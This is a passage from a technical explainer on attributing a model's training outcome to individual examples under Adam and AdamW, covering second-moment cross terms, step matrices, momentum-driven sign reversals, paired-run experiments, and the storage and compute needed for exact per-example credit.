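Suppose the batch gradient at step $t$ changes from $g$ to $g + \xi$. Subtracting the two versions of $v_t$ gives the exact change, which Liu and Li also derive:

$$\delta v_t = (1-\beta_2)\left[(g+\xi)^2 - g^2\right] = 2(1-\beta_2)\,g\,\xi + (1-\beta_2)\,\xi^2 .$$

The first moment $m_t$ changes by $(1-\beta_1)\,\xi$. Removing an example $z$ sets $\xi = -g_{t,z}/|B_t|$. For A, $\xi = -1.5$, so the linear part of the change in the second moment is $-3(1-\beta_2)$ and the quadratic part is $+2.25(1-\beta_2)$. With the linear part alone, the squared batch gradient would fall from 1 to −2, which is impossible for a square. In a large batch, $\xi$ is usually small compared with $g$, and the linear part approximates the full change much better.

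Formulas based on first derivatives keep only the linear part. Deng and colleagues found two leading terms in the error these formulas make at each later step. One comes from changes in the loss's curvature along the way and arises under any optimizer. The other comes from the quadratic part of $v$ and is specific to optimizers like Adam. It is inversely proportional to $\hat v$, so it is larger for parameters whose gradients have been small.

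If later gradients stay the same, the change in $v$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta_2$ at each step, but it alters every update in the meantime. Suppose the second batch contains only an example C with gradient 1, and let $\beta_1 = 0$ so that A and B are no longer in the numerator. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, C moves the parameter by

- $-1.00\eta$ if A and B were both in the first batch,
- $-1.26\eta$ if A was missing,
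- $-0.78\eta$ if B was missing.

C's gradient is the same in all three cases. Removing B doesn't change the first update, but it shortens the second by 22% because B partly cancelled A, which kept $v$ small and later steps long. In general, removing an example whose gradient points the same way as the rest of its batch lowers $v$ and lengthens later steps on that parameter, while removing one whose gradient points the opposite way raises $v$ and shortens them.

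An additive account credits the whole second update to C because C supplied the numerator. This is consistent, but it omits A's and B's effect on the size of the step.

Whether these effects build up depends on the later updates. If we treat $v$ as roughly constant and the later gradients as fixed, the linear effect through $v$, summed over all later steps, is $-g\,\bar m/v$ times the effect through $m$. Here $\bar m$ is an average of the later first moments, weighted by their decay. If the later updates keep changing direction, $\bar m$ is close to zero and the rescaling mostly cancels out over those steps. If the gradients are nearly constant, the ratio is close to −1 and the effects through $v$ and $m$ cancel each other, as the two terms of A's derivative did in the first step.

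The effect through $v$ also tends to come late. Liu and Li changed $m$ and $v$ separately in 32 simulated systems with quadratic losses and followed the response for 32 steps. The response peaked around step 16 after a change to $m$ and around step 26 after a change to $v$. The timing is more complicated in a full run because the parameters and both moments change together.

### Rare large gradients

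One unusual example can shrink the updates from many ordinary ones. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, constructed a one-parameter problem, with one example per step, where this happens repeatedly. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, almost every gradient is about 0.06 and points the right way, while one in a thousand is about −31.6.

Such an outlier adds roughly 1 to $v$. An ordinary gradient then moves the parameter by about 6% of the learning rate instead of the full learning rate. The outlier's part of $v$ takes about 5,500 steps to shrink to the size of an ordinary squared gradient, and by then several more outliers have usually arrived. While the outlier dominates $v$, the suppression fades at only half the rate of $v$ because Adam divides by the square root of $v$.

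Kim proved that this memory can slow training. Let $M_2 = 1/(1-\beta_2)$ be the memory length. For suitably small learning rates and long enough runs, the average size of the true gradient under Adam is at least a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{M_2}$. If the optimizer instead divides each gradient by its own absolute value, leaving only the sign as in Adam's first step, the average falls to at most a constant multiple of $1/M_2$. The proof sets $\beta_1 = 0$ and uses a problem designed to be hard, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In that problem, an example mainly affects the size of thousands of steps that are attributed to other examples under an additive account.

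### Squaring before averaging

The cross terms would disappear if Adam squared each example's gradient before averaging. For A and B, the mean of the squares is $(9+1)/2 = 5$, with 4.5 from A and 0.5 from B, whereas Adam uses the square of the mean, which is 1. The documentation for Optax, an optimizer library, gives an example with gradients of 0, −2, −4 and −6. Their mean is −3, so Adam would use 9, while the mean of their squares is 14. The two quantities differ by the variance of the gradients, so they are equal when the batch contains a single example.

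*On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) confirms that the original Adam and most implementations average the gradients in a batch before squaring. The additive version, which squares each example's gradient first, therefore can't be used to attribute a model already trained with Adam. Under the assumptions above, it averages $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ instead of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B$. With noisy gradients and a batch of 64, the denominator would be about eight times too large.

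Someone planning a new run could choose the additive version, which averages the squared gradients of individual examples. *Per-example gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2025) shows that software can compute such statistics during ordinary training, in some cases with almost no extra time or memory. The Eve optimizer, from *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021), keeps a running average $\hat v_e$ of these squares to estimate the noise in the batch gradient more accurately. But its estimate of the batch gradient's second moment is $\frac{1}{B}\hat v_e + (1-\frac{1}{B})\,\hat m^2$, and the $\hat m^2$ term reintroduces products of different examples' gradients, now including examples from different batches.

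Even if $v$ were fully additive, the update would not be, because Adam divides by the square root of $v$. With 5 in place of 1, the first update for A and B would be $-0.45\eta$, which splits into $-0.67\eta$ for A and $+0.22\eta$ for B. Comparing the update with and without each example instead gives $-1.15\eta$ for A and $+0.26\eta$ for B. The update is a sum over examples only if the denominator is fixed. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, fixes the denominator by averaging $\hat v$ over some warm-up steps, and acknowledges that the result does not reproduce Adam's full trajectory.

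## How does a change to one gradient spread through the rest of training?

Calculations that hold the later gradients fixed leave out the change's indirect effect through those gradients. To include it, Deng et al. and Liu and Li both treat $(\theta_t, m_{t-1}, v_{t-1})$ as a single state, and they derive the same matrix for how a small change to that state passes through one AdamW step.

### The step where the change happens

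Suppose the batch gradient at step $t$ changes by a small amount $\xi$. As before, $m_t$ then changes by $(1-\beta_1)\,\xi$ and $v_t$ by about $2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\xi$, without the quadratic part. The new parameters depend on both moments. For each parameter, the two sensitivities are

$$M_t = \frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial m_t} = -\frac{\eta_t}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}, \qquad V_t = \frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial v_t} = \frac{\eta_t}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}\cdot\frac{\hat m_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)^2} .$$

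$M_t$ is always negative because the optimizer steps against $m$. $V_t$ has the same sign as $\hat m_t$. When $\hat m_t$ is positive the parameter is moving down, and a larger $v$ shortens that move and leaves the parameter higher. Together they give the first change in the parameters:

$$\delta\theta_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t\,\xi, \qquad \Gamma_t = (1-\beta_1)\,M_t + 2(1-\beta_2)\,V_t\,g_t .$$

The first term is the gradient's effect on $\theta$ through $m$, and the second is its effect through $v$.

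### The later steps

From step $t+1$ on, the original and changed runs use the same batches, so their gradients differ only because their parameters differ. As under SGD, the gradients at step $s$ differ by about $H_s\,\delta\theta_s$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $\delta\theta_s$ is the change in the parameters. The Hessian's entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. With a single parameter, the Hessian is the curvature of the loss.

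Each moment keeps part of its old change and takes in part of the new one, and the parameters respond to both:

$$\delta m_s = \beta_1\,\delta m_{s-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,H_s\,\delta\theta_s ,$$

$$\delta v_s = \beta_2\,\delta v_{s-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\,H_s\,\delta\theta_s ,$$

$$\delta\theta_{s+1} = (1-\eta_s\lambda)\,\delta\theta_s + M_s\,\delta m_s + V_s\,\delta v_s .$$

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives the step matrix:

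$$J_s = \begin{pmatrix} (1-\eta_s\lambda)I + \Gamma_s H_s & \beta_1 M_s & \beta_2 V_s \\ (1-\beta_1)H_s & \beta_1 I & 0 \\ 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s H_s & 0 & \beta_2 I \end{pmatrix} .$$

Here $g_s$, $M_s$, $V_s$ and $\Gamma_s$ are diagonal matrices, which multiply each parameter by its own number. The first column shows the effects of a change in $\theta$. The change stays in $\theta$, slightly reduced by weight decay. It also alters the next gradient through the Hessian, and that gradient then affects $m$, $v$ and $\theta$. A fraction $\beta_1$ of a change in $m$ and a fraction $\beta_2$ of a change in $v$ carry over to the next step, and both changes also move $\theta$. The two zeros mean that $m$ and $v$ affect each other only through the parameters.

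If we delete every term containing $H_s$, only the direct route remains. The other blocks act on each parameter separately, so a change in one parameter's gradient can reach other parameters only through the Hessian $H_s$. For a model with a billion parameters, $H_s$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so software computes the product $H_s\,\delta\theta_s$ without storing $H_s$.

Multiplying the matrices in order carries the change to the end of the run:

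$$\begin{pmatrix} \delta\theta_T \\ \delta m_{T-1} \\ \delta v_{T-1} \end{pmatrix} \approx J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1} \begin{pmatrix} \Gamma_t \\ (1-\beta_1)I \\ 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t \end{pmatrix} \xi .$$

The loss on a test example then changes by about $\nabla\ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})\cdot\delta\theta_T$. With $\xi = -g_{t,z}/|B_t|$, this approximates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect of example $z$. Tracing examples forwards like this would take a separate pass for each one, but a calculation that runs backwards through training can cover them all together.

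The matrix also contains feedback loops. If the loss curves upwards along a parameter, a change that raises the parameter also raises its gradient and $m$, so the optimizer pushes the parameter back down. Feedback through $m$ therefore opposes the change, while feedback through $v$ can oppose or reinforce it. Liu and Li show that, with upward curvature, feedback through $v$ reinforces the change when the current gradient and $m$ have the same sign. If both are positive, raising the parameter increases its squared gradient and $v$, which shortens the step down, so the parameter stays high for longer.

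### An influence that changes sign

A one-parameter model with a quadratic loss is enough to show the feedback through $m$. *Why Momentum Really Works* recommends quadratics for this purpose because they can be solved exactly and still reproduce momentum's local behavior in real problems.

Let the curvature be 1, the learning rate $0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, without the second moment, bias correction or weight decay. At one step, the gradient is larger by 1 than it would have been. This adds 0.1 to $m$ and moves the parameter by $-0.01$. The step matrix for all later steps is

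$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & -0.09 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Let $x_n$ be the change in the parameter after $n$ steps, counting the step with the larger gradient as the first. Eliminating $m$ from the two equations leaves

$$x_{n+1} = 1.89\,x_n - 0.9\,x_{n-1}, \qquad x_0 = 0, \quad x_1 = -0.01 .$$

*Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (2018) analyses recurrences of this form, whose solutions can grow far beyond their starting values before they shrink. Under plain SGD, the same extra gradient would move the parameter by $-0.1$ immediately, and each later step would remove a tenth of the remaining shift.

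| Steps | Change under SGD | Change with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.010 |
| 6 | −0.059 | −0.044 |
| 12 | −0.031 | −0.055 |
| 20 | −0.014 | −0.041 |
| 30 | −0.005 | −0.012 |
| 36 | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| 47 | −0.001 | +0.008 |

With momentum, the change grows to more than five times its first value, peaks at step 12, and has the opposite sign from step 36. It reverses because the later gradients change too. If they stayed fixed, the direct effect would keep moving the parameter down towards $-0.1$, following the weights that Sweeney calculated. The parameter would be at $-0.072$ by step 12, but the changes in later gradients have pushed it back up by 0.016. By step 36 they have pushed it up by 0.098, which cancels the direct effect. At that point $m$ still contains gradients from the steps when the parameter was too low, so the parameter keeps rising and overshoots.

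Momentum changes only the timing here. Adding up the change over all steps gives $-1$ with either optimizer.

An influence score for a model trained with momentum therefore depends on when it is measured. If the test loss rises with this parameter throughout, the extra gradient lowers the loss at a checkpoint 12 steps later and raises it at one 47 steps later. A one-step contribution would include only the initial change of $-0.01$. SGD can also reverse a change, but only if the curvature times the learning rate exceeds 1, and in this example it is 0.1.

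The reversal depends on the curvature. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the threshold above which a direction oscillates, which in the notation here is

$$\frac{(1-\sqrt{\beta_1})^2}{\eta\,(1-\beta_1)} \approx 0.26 .$$

With a curvature of 0.1, the change would peak at about $-0.084$ around step 26 and then fade without changing sign. When a direction does oscillate, the swings shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{\beta_1}$ per step, as *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) notes, regardless of the learning rate or curvature. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ this factor is 0.949, so the swings take about 13 steps to halve, twice as long as a gradient's weight in $m$ takes. A neural network has many directions with different curvatures, so an example's effect on a test loss combines responses that peak at different times.

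### Tests with paired runs

Liu and Li tested the step matrix on pairs of AdamW runs that start from the same state. At one step, the control run uses the average gradient of a few reference batches, and the other run uses the gradient of a different batch. Both then train on the same batches, so any later difference in their loss on a fixed set of test data comes from that one gradient. Liu and Li recorded the signed difference after every step.

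The late peaks after changes to $m$ and $v$, near steps 16 and 26, come from Liu and Li's first experiment, on quadratic systems with 512 parameters whose losses varied from batch to batch. They copied the change in one part of the state at a time into the control run. The effect of the change in $\theta$ alone peaked much earlier, near step 6. On their standard test loss, the change in $m$ alone produced a peak almost five times as high as the change in $\theta$ alone, and 93% as high as all three changes together. Including the change in $v$ lowered the combined peak slightly.

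A longer memory delayed and enlarged the effect. Liu and Li raised $\beta_1$ from 0.5 to 0.99 while keeping the first movement of the parameters the same. The effect then peaked at step 32, the last one they measured, instead of at about step 5, and its peak was about 70 times as high.

They also built sets of 16 gradient changes that all had the same immediate effect on the test loss, so any score based on that effect would be equal for all 16. Their later effects still differed, and on the standard test loss the typical peak was six times the immediate effect. The step matrices predicted the order of the peaks almost perfectly, with a median rank correlation of 0.993, where 1 means an identical order. The size of the gradient change did not predict the order, with a correlation of −0.06. The peaks differed little on this test loss, with a standard deviation of about 9% of the average. On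 a second test loss, which Liu and Li designed so that its gradient would change direction during the run, the standard deviation was 46% of the average and the step matrices' correlation was 1.000.

Liu and Li next tested two neural networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a convolutional network with about 95,000 parameters and a fully connected network with about 855,000. They trained 16 copies of each for 100 steps, applied 12 different gradient changes to each copy and followed the effects for 12 steps. They also tested Pythia language models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each size on three kinds of text for 500 steps, applied eight gradient changes and followed the effects for eight steps. For these larger models, they estimated the linear response numerically instead of building the matrices.

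The table gives the median rank correlation between each of three scores and the largest later effect. The exact one-step effect is the actual difference in test loss right after the changed update.

| Score | Convolutional network | Fully connected network | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear model | 0.888 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Exact one-step effect | 0.545 | 0.566 | 0.762 |
| Size of the gradient change | 0.535 | 0.336 | −0.119 |

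In the CIFAR-10 networks, the full model ranked later effects much better than the exact one-step effect did. The optimizer's memory does not explain all of this advantage. A simpler version, which kept the first parameter change fixed and only updated the gradient of the test loss as the control run progressed, reached 0.755 on the convolutional network and 0.668 on the fully connected one, where its gap to the full model was not statistically significant. The clearest evidence for memory in these networks comes from copying the changes in $m$ and $\theta$ separately. Summed over the 12 steps, the change in $m$ alone produced about 82% of the full effect in both architectures, while the change in $\theta$ alone produced 22% and 25%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the changes partly cancel.

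On the Pythia models, the full model had no overall advantage. It ranked the effects better in five of the nine combinations of model and text, and the one-step effect did better in the other four, including all three with web text. The window may have been too short for the delay to matter much, since eight steps apply only 57% of a gradient's weight in $m$. Liu and Li tested only eight gradient changes per combination, with a single random seed, so individual correlations are uncertain. The linear model correctly predicted whether the largest effect would raise or lower the loss in 65 of 72 cases.

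### Predicting an effect before the later batches are known

The matrices $J_{t+1}, J_{t+2}, \ldots$ depend on batches that come after the changed gradient. Someone studying a finished run has those batches, but someone choosing data during training doesn't have them yet. If an example's effect depended mainly on later batches, nobody could estimate it at the time.

Liu and Li tested this by keeping the optimizer state and the gradient change fixed while drawing 32 different sequences of later batches. They again used gradient changes with identical immediate effects, and measured the largest effect of each change in every sequence. They then compared how much the average effect varied between gradient changes with how much the effect of the same change varied between sequences. The table shows the share of variation that comes from differences between gradient changes, so a share of 1 would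 mean that the later batches made no difference. The last column gives the rank correlation between the average effects and predictions made by repeating one step matrix, computed from the current reference batches, for all later steps.

| System | Share of variation due to the gradient change | Correlation of one sequence's ranking with the average | Correlation of the repeated-matrix prediction |
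|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic systems | 0.730 | 0.909 | −0.066 |
| Fully connected network | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Convolutional network | 0.700 | 0.872 | 0.755 |

In all three systems, the current state and the gradient change determined most of the variation in size. The later batches mattered less, presumably because they all came from the same source and so affected the change in similar ways.

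Getting this information in advance is a separate problem. The repeated matrix worked well for the two networks but failed completely for the quadratic systems. Liu and Li think the most likely reason is that the dynamics at the time of the change did not predict the later dynamics well. They also followed the quadratic systems for 32 steps instead of 12, which gave conditions more time to change.

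The practical gain for ordinary batches is smaller than the table suggests, because the immediate effect then also helps predict the later effect. Without the matching, the exact one-step effect had correlations of 0.661 and 0.619 with the average later effect in the two networks, compared with 0.734 and 0.752 for the repeated matrix. In the quadratic systems, the one-step effect predicted better, at 0.801 against 0.659. The experiment measured only the size of the effects, so it does not show how often a different sequence of batches would turn a helpful gradient into a harmful one. Liu and Li did not repeat it on language models.

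### Where the linear approximation fails

All of these formulas assume that doubling the gradient change doubles its effect. Liu and Li tested this by scaling their gradient changes down. At one sixteenth of full size, the linear prediction of the response over time had a median error of about 4 to 5% in the CIFAR-10 networks and 4% in the Pythia models. At full size, the median error was 39% for both the convolutional network and Pythia, and 63% for the fully connected network. The prediction was therefore much better at ranking full-size changes than at estimating their magnitude.

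The smaller scales are more relevant to attribution because removing an example changes only one term in the batch's average gradient, whereas a full-size change here replaces the whole batch's gradient with another's. If the examples' gradients are mostly independent noise, removing one from a batch of 128, the size used for CIFAR-10, changes the gradient by roughly a tenth as much as a full-size change. Each Pythia batch held a single sequence, so removing an example would be comparable to a full-size change.

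The convolutional network also had kinks because it used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A small change in the parameters can push a unit's input across zero, where the unit's slope jumps. In a smooth network, halving the gradient change should cut the linear model's error to a quarter. It did so at every step in the fully connected network, which used a smooth alternative to ReLU. In the convolutional network, it did so at the first step, but by the twelfth, when more units' inputs had crossed zero, it cut the error only to a little under half.

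The second moment creates a different problem for parameters that have had almost no gradient, because $V_t$ can grow without limit as $\hat v_t$ approaches zero. In an extreme case, with the Pythia models on encyclopedia text, copying the change in $m$ into the control run without the matching change in $v$ altered the test loss by between 8.6 and 50. Copying both altered it by about 0.01. This probably happened because the new gradient reached parameters whose $v$ was still tiny, and dividing the new $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$ produced enormous steps. Normal training avoids this problem because the same gradient enters both moments, but a calculation that updates $m$ and freezes $v$ would not avoid it.

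Even an exact derivative can be useless if the outcome of training changes too abruptly. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) differentiated through whole training runs and found that the derivatives were often infinite in standard set-ups. They traced this to the training process itself, whose outcome did not vary smoothly with its inputs. Widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving the normalization layers made the outcome vary more smoothly, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The reliability of a linear influence estimate therefore depends partly on choices people make before training.

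Training is especially sensitive to small changes at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier at a chosen point in training, slightly altered the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches with all other randomness fixed. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, separated by a region of higher loss. The same alteration had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Most of these experiments used SGD, and switching to Adam made training less stable.

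The distance between the copies also grew along nearly the same curve whatever the size of the alteration, whereas under a linear model it would be proportional to that size. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights directly, but a changed gradient also alters the weights at the first step that uses it. Removing an example from the first few batches could therefore change the final model a great deal in ways that have little to do with the example's content, since almost any other small alteration would have done the same. Liu and Li avoided most of this instability by starting their comparisons after at least 40 steps and following them for at most 32 in the main tests. Deng and colleagues found that over longer stretches, the linear model's error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left.

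## What would have to be stored to credit every example?

An additive account divides a training run among its examples, so it requires each example's contribution to every update. Adam's saved state does not contain those contributions. Even the first moment, which is a weighted sum of past gradients, stores only the total. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a parameter whose gradient is 1 in each of the first two steps has $0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19$ in its buffer. Gradients of 0 and then 1.9 also give 0.19, although the first batch contributed nothing.

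The second moment would differ between these two histories. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it would be about 0.0020 after the first and 0.0036 after the second. But $m$ and $v$ are only two numbers per parameter, so after three or more steps different histories can produce the same values of both.

Saving $m$ after every step reveals more, because two successive values determine the batch gradient:

$$g_s = \frac{m_s - \beta_1 m_{s-1}}{1-\beta_1} .$$

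*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for attribution in large language models that recovers batch gradients from saved moments. But a batch gradient of 1 could be the average of two examples' gradients of 1 and 1, or of 3 and −1. Crediting single examples therefore requires recording their gradients before they are averaged.

### A buffer for every example

The most direct solution is to give each example $z$ its own momentum buffer:

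$$m_s^{(z)} = \beta_1\, m_{s-1}^{(z)} + (1-\beta_1)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[z \in B_s]}{|B_s|}\; g_{s,z} .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[z \in B_s]$ is 1 if $z$ is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Every buffer starts at zero, decays by $\beta_1$ at each step, and adds only its own example's gradient. If the buffers sum to $m_{s-1}$ before a step, they sum to $\beta_1 m_{s-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_s = m_s$ after it, so they always sum exactly to Adam's first moment.

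In the earlier two-step run with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, A's buffer holds −5 and then −2.5, while B's holds 0 and then −1.75. With a step size of 0.1, A moves the parameter by 0.5 and then 0.25, and B moves it by 0.175. These moves add up to the final value of 0.925.

Many training runs also clip gradients, shrinking the whole batch gradient when its length exceeds a limit. The buffers stay exact if every example's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the record must include that factor or enough information to recompute it.

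For a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, one buffer takes up 4 gigabytes, so keeping a buffer for each of a million training examples would take 4 petabytes. Most of these buffers would hold values near zero at any moment, because a gradient keeps only 1% of its original weight after 44 steps. But even keeping just the gradients from the last 44 steps, at a batch size of 512, would mean storing 22,528 of them, or about 90 terabytes.

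Adam's own state adds little to the storage needed to credit every example. At each step, the attribution method of Deng and colleagues has to save one gradient per example, plus the batch gradient and Adam's two moments. For a batch of 512, that is 512 vectors for the examples and three for everything else.

Some gradients have a more compact exact form. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for a text of $n$ tokens is

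$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j\, a_j^{\top} ,$$

where $a_j$ is the layer's input at token $j$ and $u_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. Liu and colleagues can store these vectors instead of the full matrix. With $N_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $N_{\text{out}}$ outputs, this takes $n(N_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}})$ numbers instead of $N_{\text{in}}N_{\text{out}}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a text of 512 tokens needs a quarter of the space, but a text of 8,192 tokens needs four times as much. Even a fourfold saving would leave a petabyte in the example above.

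Going further means giving up exactness. Random projection, a common way to compress gradients, mixes parameters together, but Adam scales each one separately. Deng and colleagues, who call full-size storage "prohibitive at modern scale", therefore keep the gradients of a random subset of parameters, and the resulting shares cover only that subset.

### Recomputing the gradients instead

Anyone who has the parameters from step $i$ and knows which examples were in the batch can recompute each example's gradient. The record then needs one copy of the parameters per step instead of one gradient per example. A single pass through a million examples in batches of 512 takes about 1,950 steps, so the copies take up 7.8 terabytes. They do not have to include $m$ and $v$, because both moments start at zero and can be rebuilt from the recomputed batch gradients. But every training gradient has to be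 computed a second time, which takes roughly as much work as the original run.

Even most of the parameter copies are unnecessary if training can be repeated exactly. Engstrom and colleagues point out that rerunning deterministic training from an earlier saved point restores any later state, though this requires recomputing the steps in between. Saving the parameters and both moments every 100 steps would take about 240 gigabytes for the same run.

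| Record for a billion parameters and a million examples | Storage |
|---|---|
| Adam's first moment at one step | 4 GB |
| Parameters and both moments, every 100 steps | 240 GB |
| Parameters at every step | 7.8 TB |
| Per-example gradients from the last 44 steps | 90 TB |
| A buffer for every example | 4 PB |

The smaller records depend on details that ordinary training runs often leave out. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model built for auditing, lists two requirements for an exact replay. Every operation must give the same result down to the last bit, and the replay must process the same tokens in the same order. Ordinary data loaders can fail the second requirement when the number or arrangement of machines changes. The OPEN-1B run therefore draws its data from a single numbered stream, which depends only on the random seed and the list of source files. Each optimizer step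 uses a fixed range of that stream, whatever the hardware.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) replays training to delete data from a model, and it needs a similar record. Its software resets the random number generators before every microbatch, the small part of a batch that a machine processes at once, and takes the learning rate from a written plan. Its guarantee of exact replay also depends on the software and hardware environment. A conventionally trained model usually lacks the plan, these controls and suitable checkpoints, so exact replay generally can't be guaranteed afterwards.

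Small differences between the recomputed and original gradients matter less when the parameters from every step are available, because each gradient is recomputed from the correct parameters. In a replay from a distant checkpoint, rounding differences could accumulate and produce a different model, much as changing a single weight did in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues.

### The exact division for AdamW

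Adding up the buffers explains how the parameters moved. Explaining what the model predicts also requires converting those movements into changes in the prediction, which is rarely a linear function of the parameters.

Domingos (2020) showed in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that, as the learning rate approaches zero, a trained model's prediction equals its initial prediction plus a weighted sum over the training examples. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) made the sum exact for gradient descent with steps of ordinary size. Eichin and colleagues extended the result to AdamW in their ExPLAIND framework, which includes minibatches, weight decay and changing learning rates.

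Let $f(\theta, x)$ be the model's prediction for a test input $x$, for example the score it gives to one class. The total change in the prediction is the sum of its changes at each step, so it is enough to divide one step. Draw a straight line from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$ and average the gradient of the prediction along it:

$$\bar G_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\theta_s + u\,(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s),\, x\big)\, du .$$

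By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the prediction is exactly this average gradient times the movement of the parameters:

$$f(\theta_{s+1}, x) - f(\theta_s, x) = \bar G_s(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s) .$$

The averaging can matter a lot. Suppose the prediction in the two-step run is $\theta^2$. As the parameter moves from 0 to 0.5 to 0.925, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.25 to 0.856. Multiplying each step by the gradient at its start gives a total rise of 0.425, about half the real one. Using the average gradients, 0.5 and 1.425, gives the exact total.

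The next part of the proof replaces the movement of the parameters with the AdamW update and expands $m$ into all the gradients it contains. Each example then has a training term that sums over every step so far in which the example appeared:

$$\phi_s(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{s} \alpha_{s,i}\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[z\in B_i]}{|B_i|}\cdot\frac{g_{i,z}}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon} .$$

The coefficient $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the one given earlier, which combines the learning rate, the geometric weight and the bias correction. The training term is therefore the example's own momentum buffer, with bias correction and Adam's usual scaling applied. Adding up all the steps gives the theorem:

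$$f(\theta_T, x) = f(\theta_0, x) \;-\; \sum_{z}\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \bar G_s(x)\cdot\phi_s(z) \;-\; \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \eta_s\lambda\, \bar G_s(x)\cdot\theta_s .$$

The middle term, with its minus sign, gives each example's share. In the two-step run, A's share is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 1.425 \times 0.25 = 0.606$ and B's is $1.425 \times 0.175 = 0.249$. Apart from rounding, these add up to the final prediction of 0.856. Replacing $f$ in the theorem with a test loss, the difference between two class scores, or the activity of a layer inside the network gives each example's share of that quantity instead.

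The last term is the effect of weight decay, which does not come from any training example and can be large. Eichin and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, with a weight decay coefficient of 4. Near the end of training, the total size of the weight-decay effects exceeded that of the effects they credited to the data.

The theorem expands $m$ but not $v$. As in the two-example calculation, the denominator keeps the value it had in the actual run, and the equation holds whichever examples produced that value.

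The straight line between successive parameters is another choice. Bell and colleagues note that changing the parameters one at a time would also give an exact result. Suppose the prediction is $\theta_1\theta_2$ and both parameters move from 0 to 1, the first because of example A and the second because of example B. Along the straight line, each example receives 0.5. If $\theta_1$ moves first, the prediction stays at 0 until $\theta_2$ moves, so A receives 0 and B receives 1. In both cases the shares add up to the full change in the prediction, so exactness alone does not determine the shares.

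The formula can also be rearranged to avoid the per-example buffers. Instead of following each gradient forwards through later updates, one can collect the later test gradients in a single vector for each test input. Working back from the last step, with $r_T = 0$,

$$r_s = \frac{\eta_s}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}}\cdot\frac{\bar G_s(x)}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon} + \beta_1\, r_{s+1} .$$

The gradient of $z$ from step $s$ then contributes $-\frac{1-\beta_1}{|B_s|}\, r_s\cdot g_{s,z}$ to the prediction. For A in the two-step run, this again gives 0.606 if we leave out the bias correction and the scaling as before. Software can compute each training gradient, take its dot product with $r_s$, and discard it. It needs the parameters and $\hat v$ at every step, from storage or replay, and one extra vector for each prediction.

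### Checking the sum, and what it costs

A computer can only approximate the integral, by averaging the gradient at several points along each step. Eichin and colleagues compared the reconstructed predictions with the real ones for three models. The table gives the share of classification decisions that the reconstruction reproduced.

| Model and task | Optimizer | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
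|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, telling cats from dogs | SGD with momentum | 99.7% | 100% |
| Transformer, addition modulo 113 | AdamW | 74.8% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | AdamW | 99.8% | 100% |

With 100 points, the predicted probabilities also matched those of the original models almost perfectly. The transformer's result with 10 points shows that a coarse approximation can make a theoretically exact formula inaccurate. Bell and colleagues similarly needed 200 points for a close match on handwritten digits.

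This test checks the total and the code that computes it, but not how credit is divided among the examples, because moving credit from one example to another would leave the total unchanged.

Training and retraining the models took less than five hours on part of an Nvidia A100 processor, but one full calculation of the influence scores took about 20 hours on a faster H200. Including debugging and additional experiments, Eichin and colleagues ran the calculation 12 times, for a total of about 240 hours.

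Much of the computation goes into gradients of the test losses. In the 1,950-step run above, using 100 points per step would require 195,000 gradients for each test loss. Five test losses would require about as many gradients as a full pass through the million training examples.

The scores themselves can also be too numerous to store. A complete table has an entry for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. For the transformer, that means 1,939 steps, roughly 100,000 parameters, 4,000 training examples and 115 outputs. At four bytes per entry, the table would take about 350 terabytes for a single test question. Eichin and colleagues therefore sum the scores over any dimensions they do not need, and summing over groups of examples reduces the storage further.

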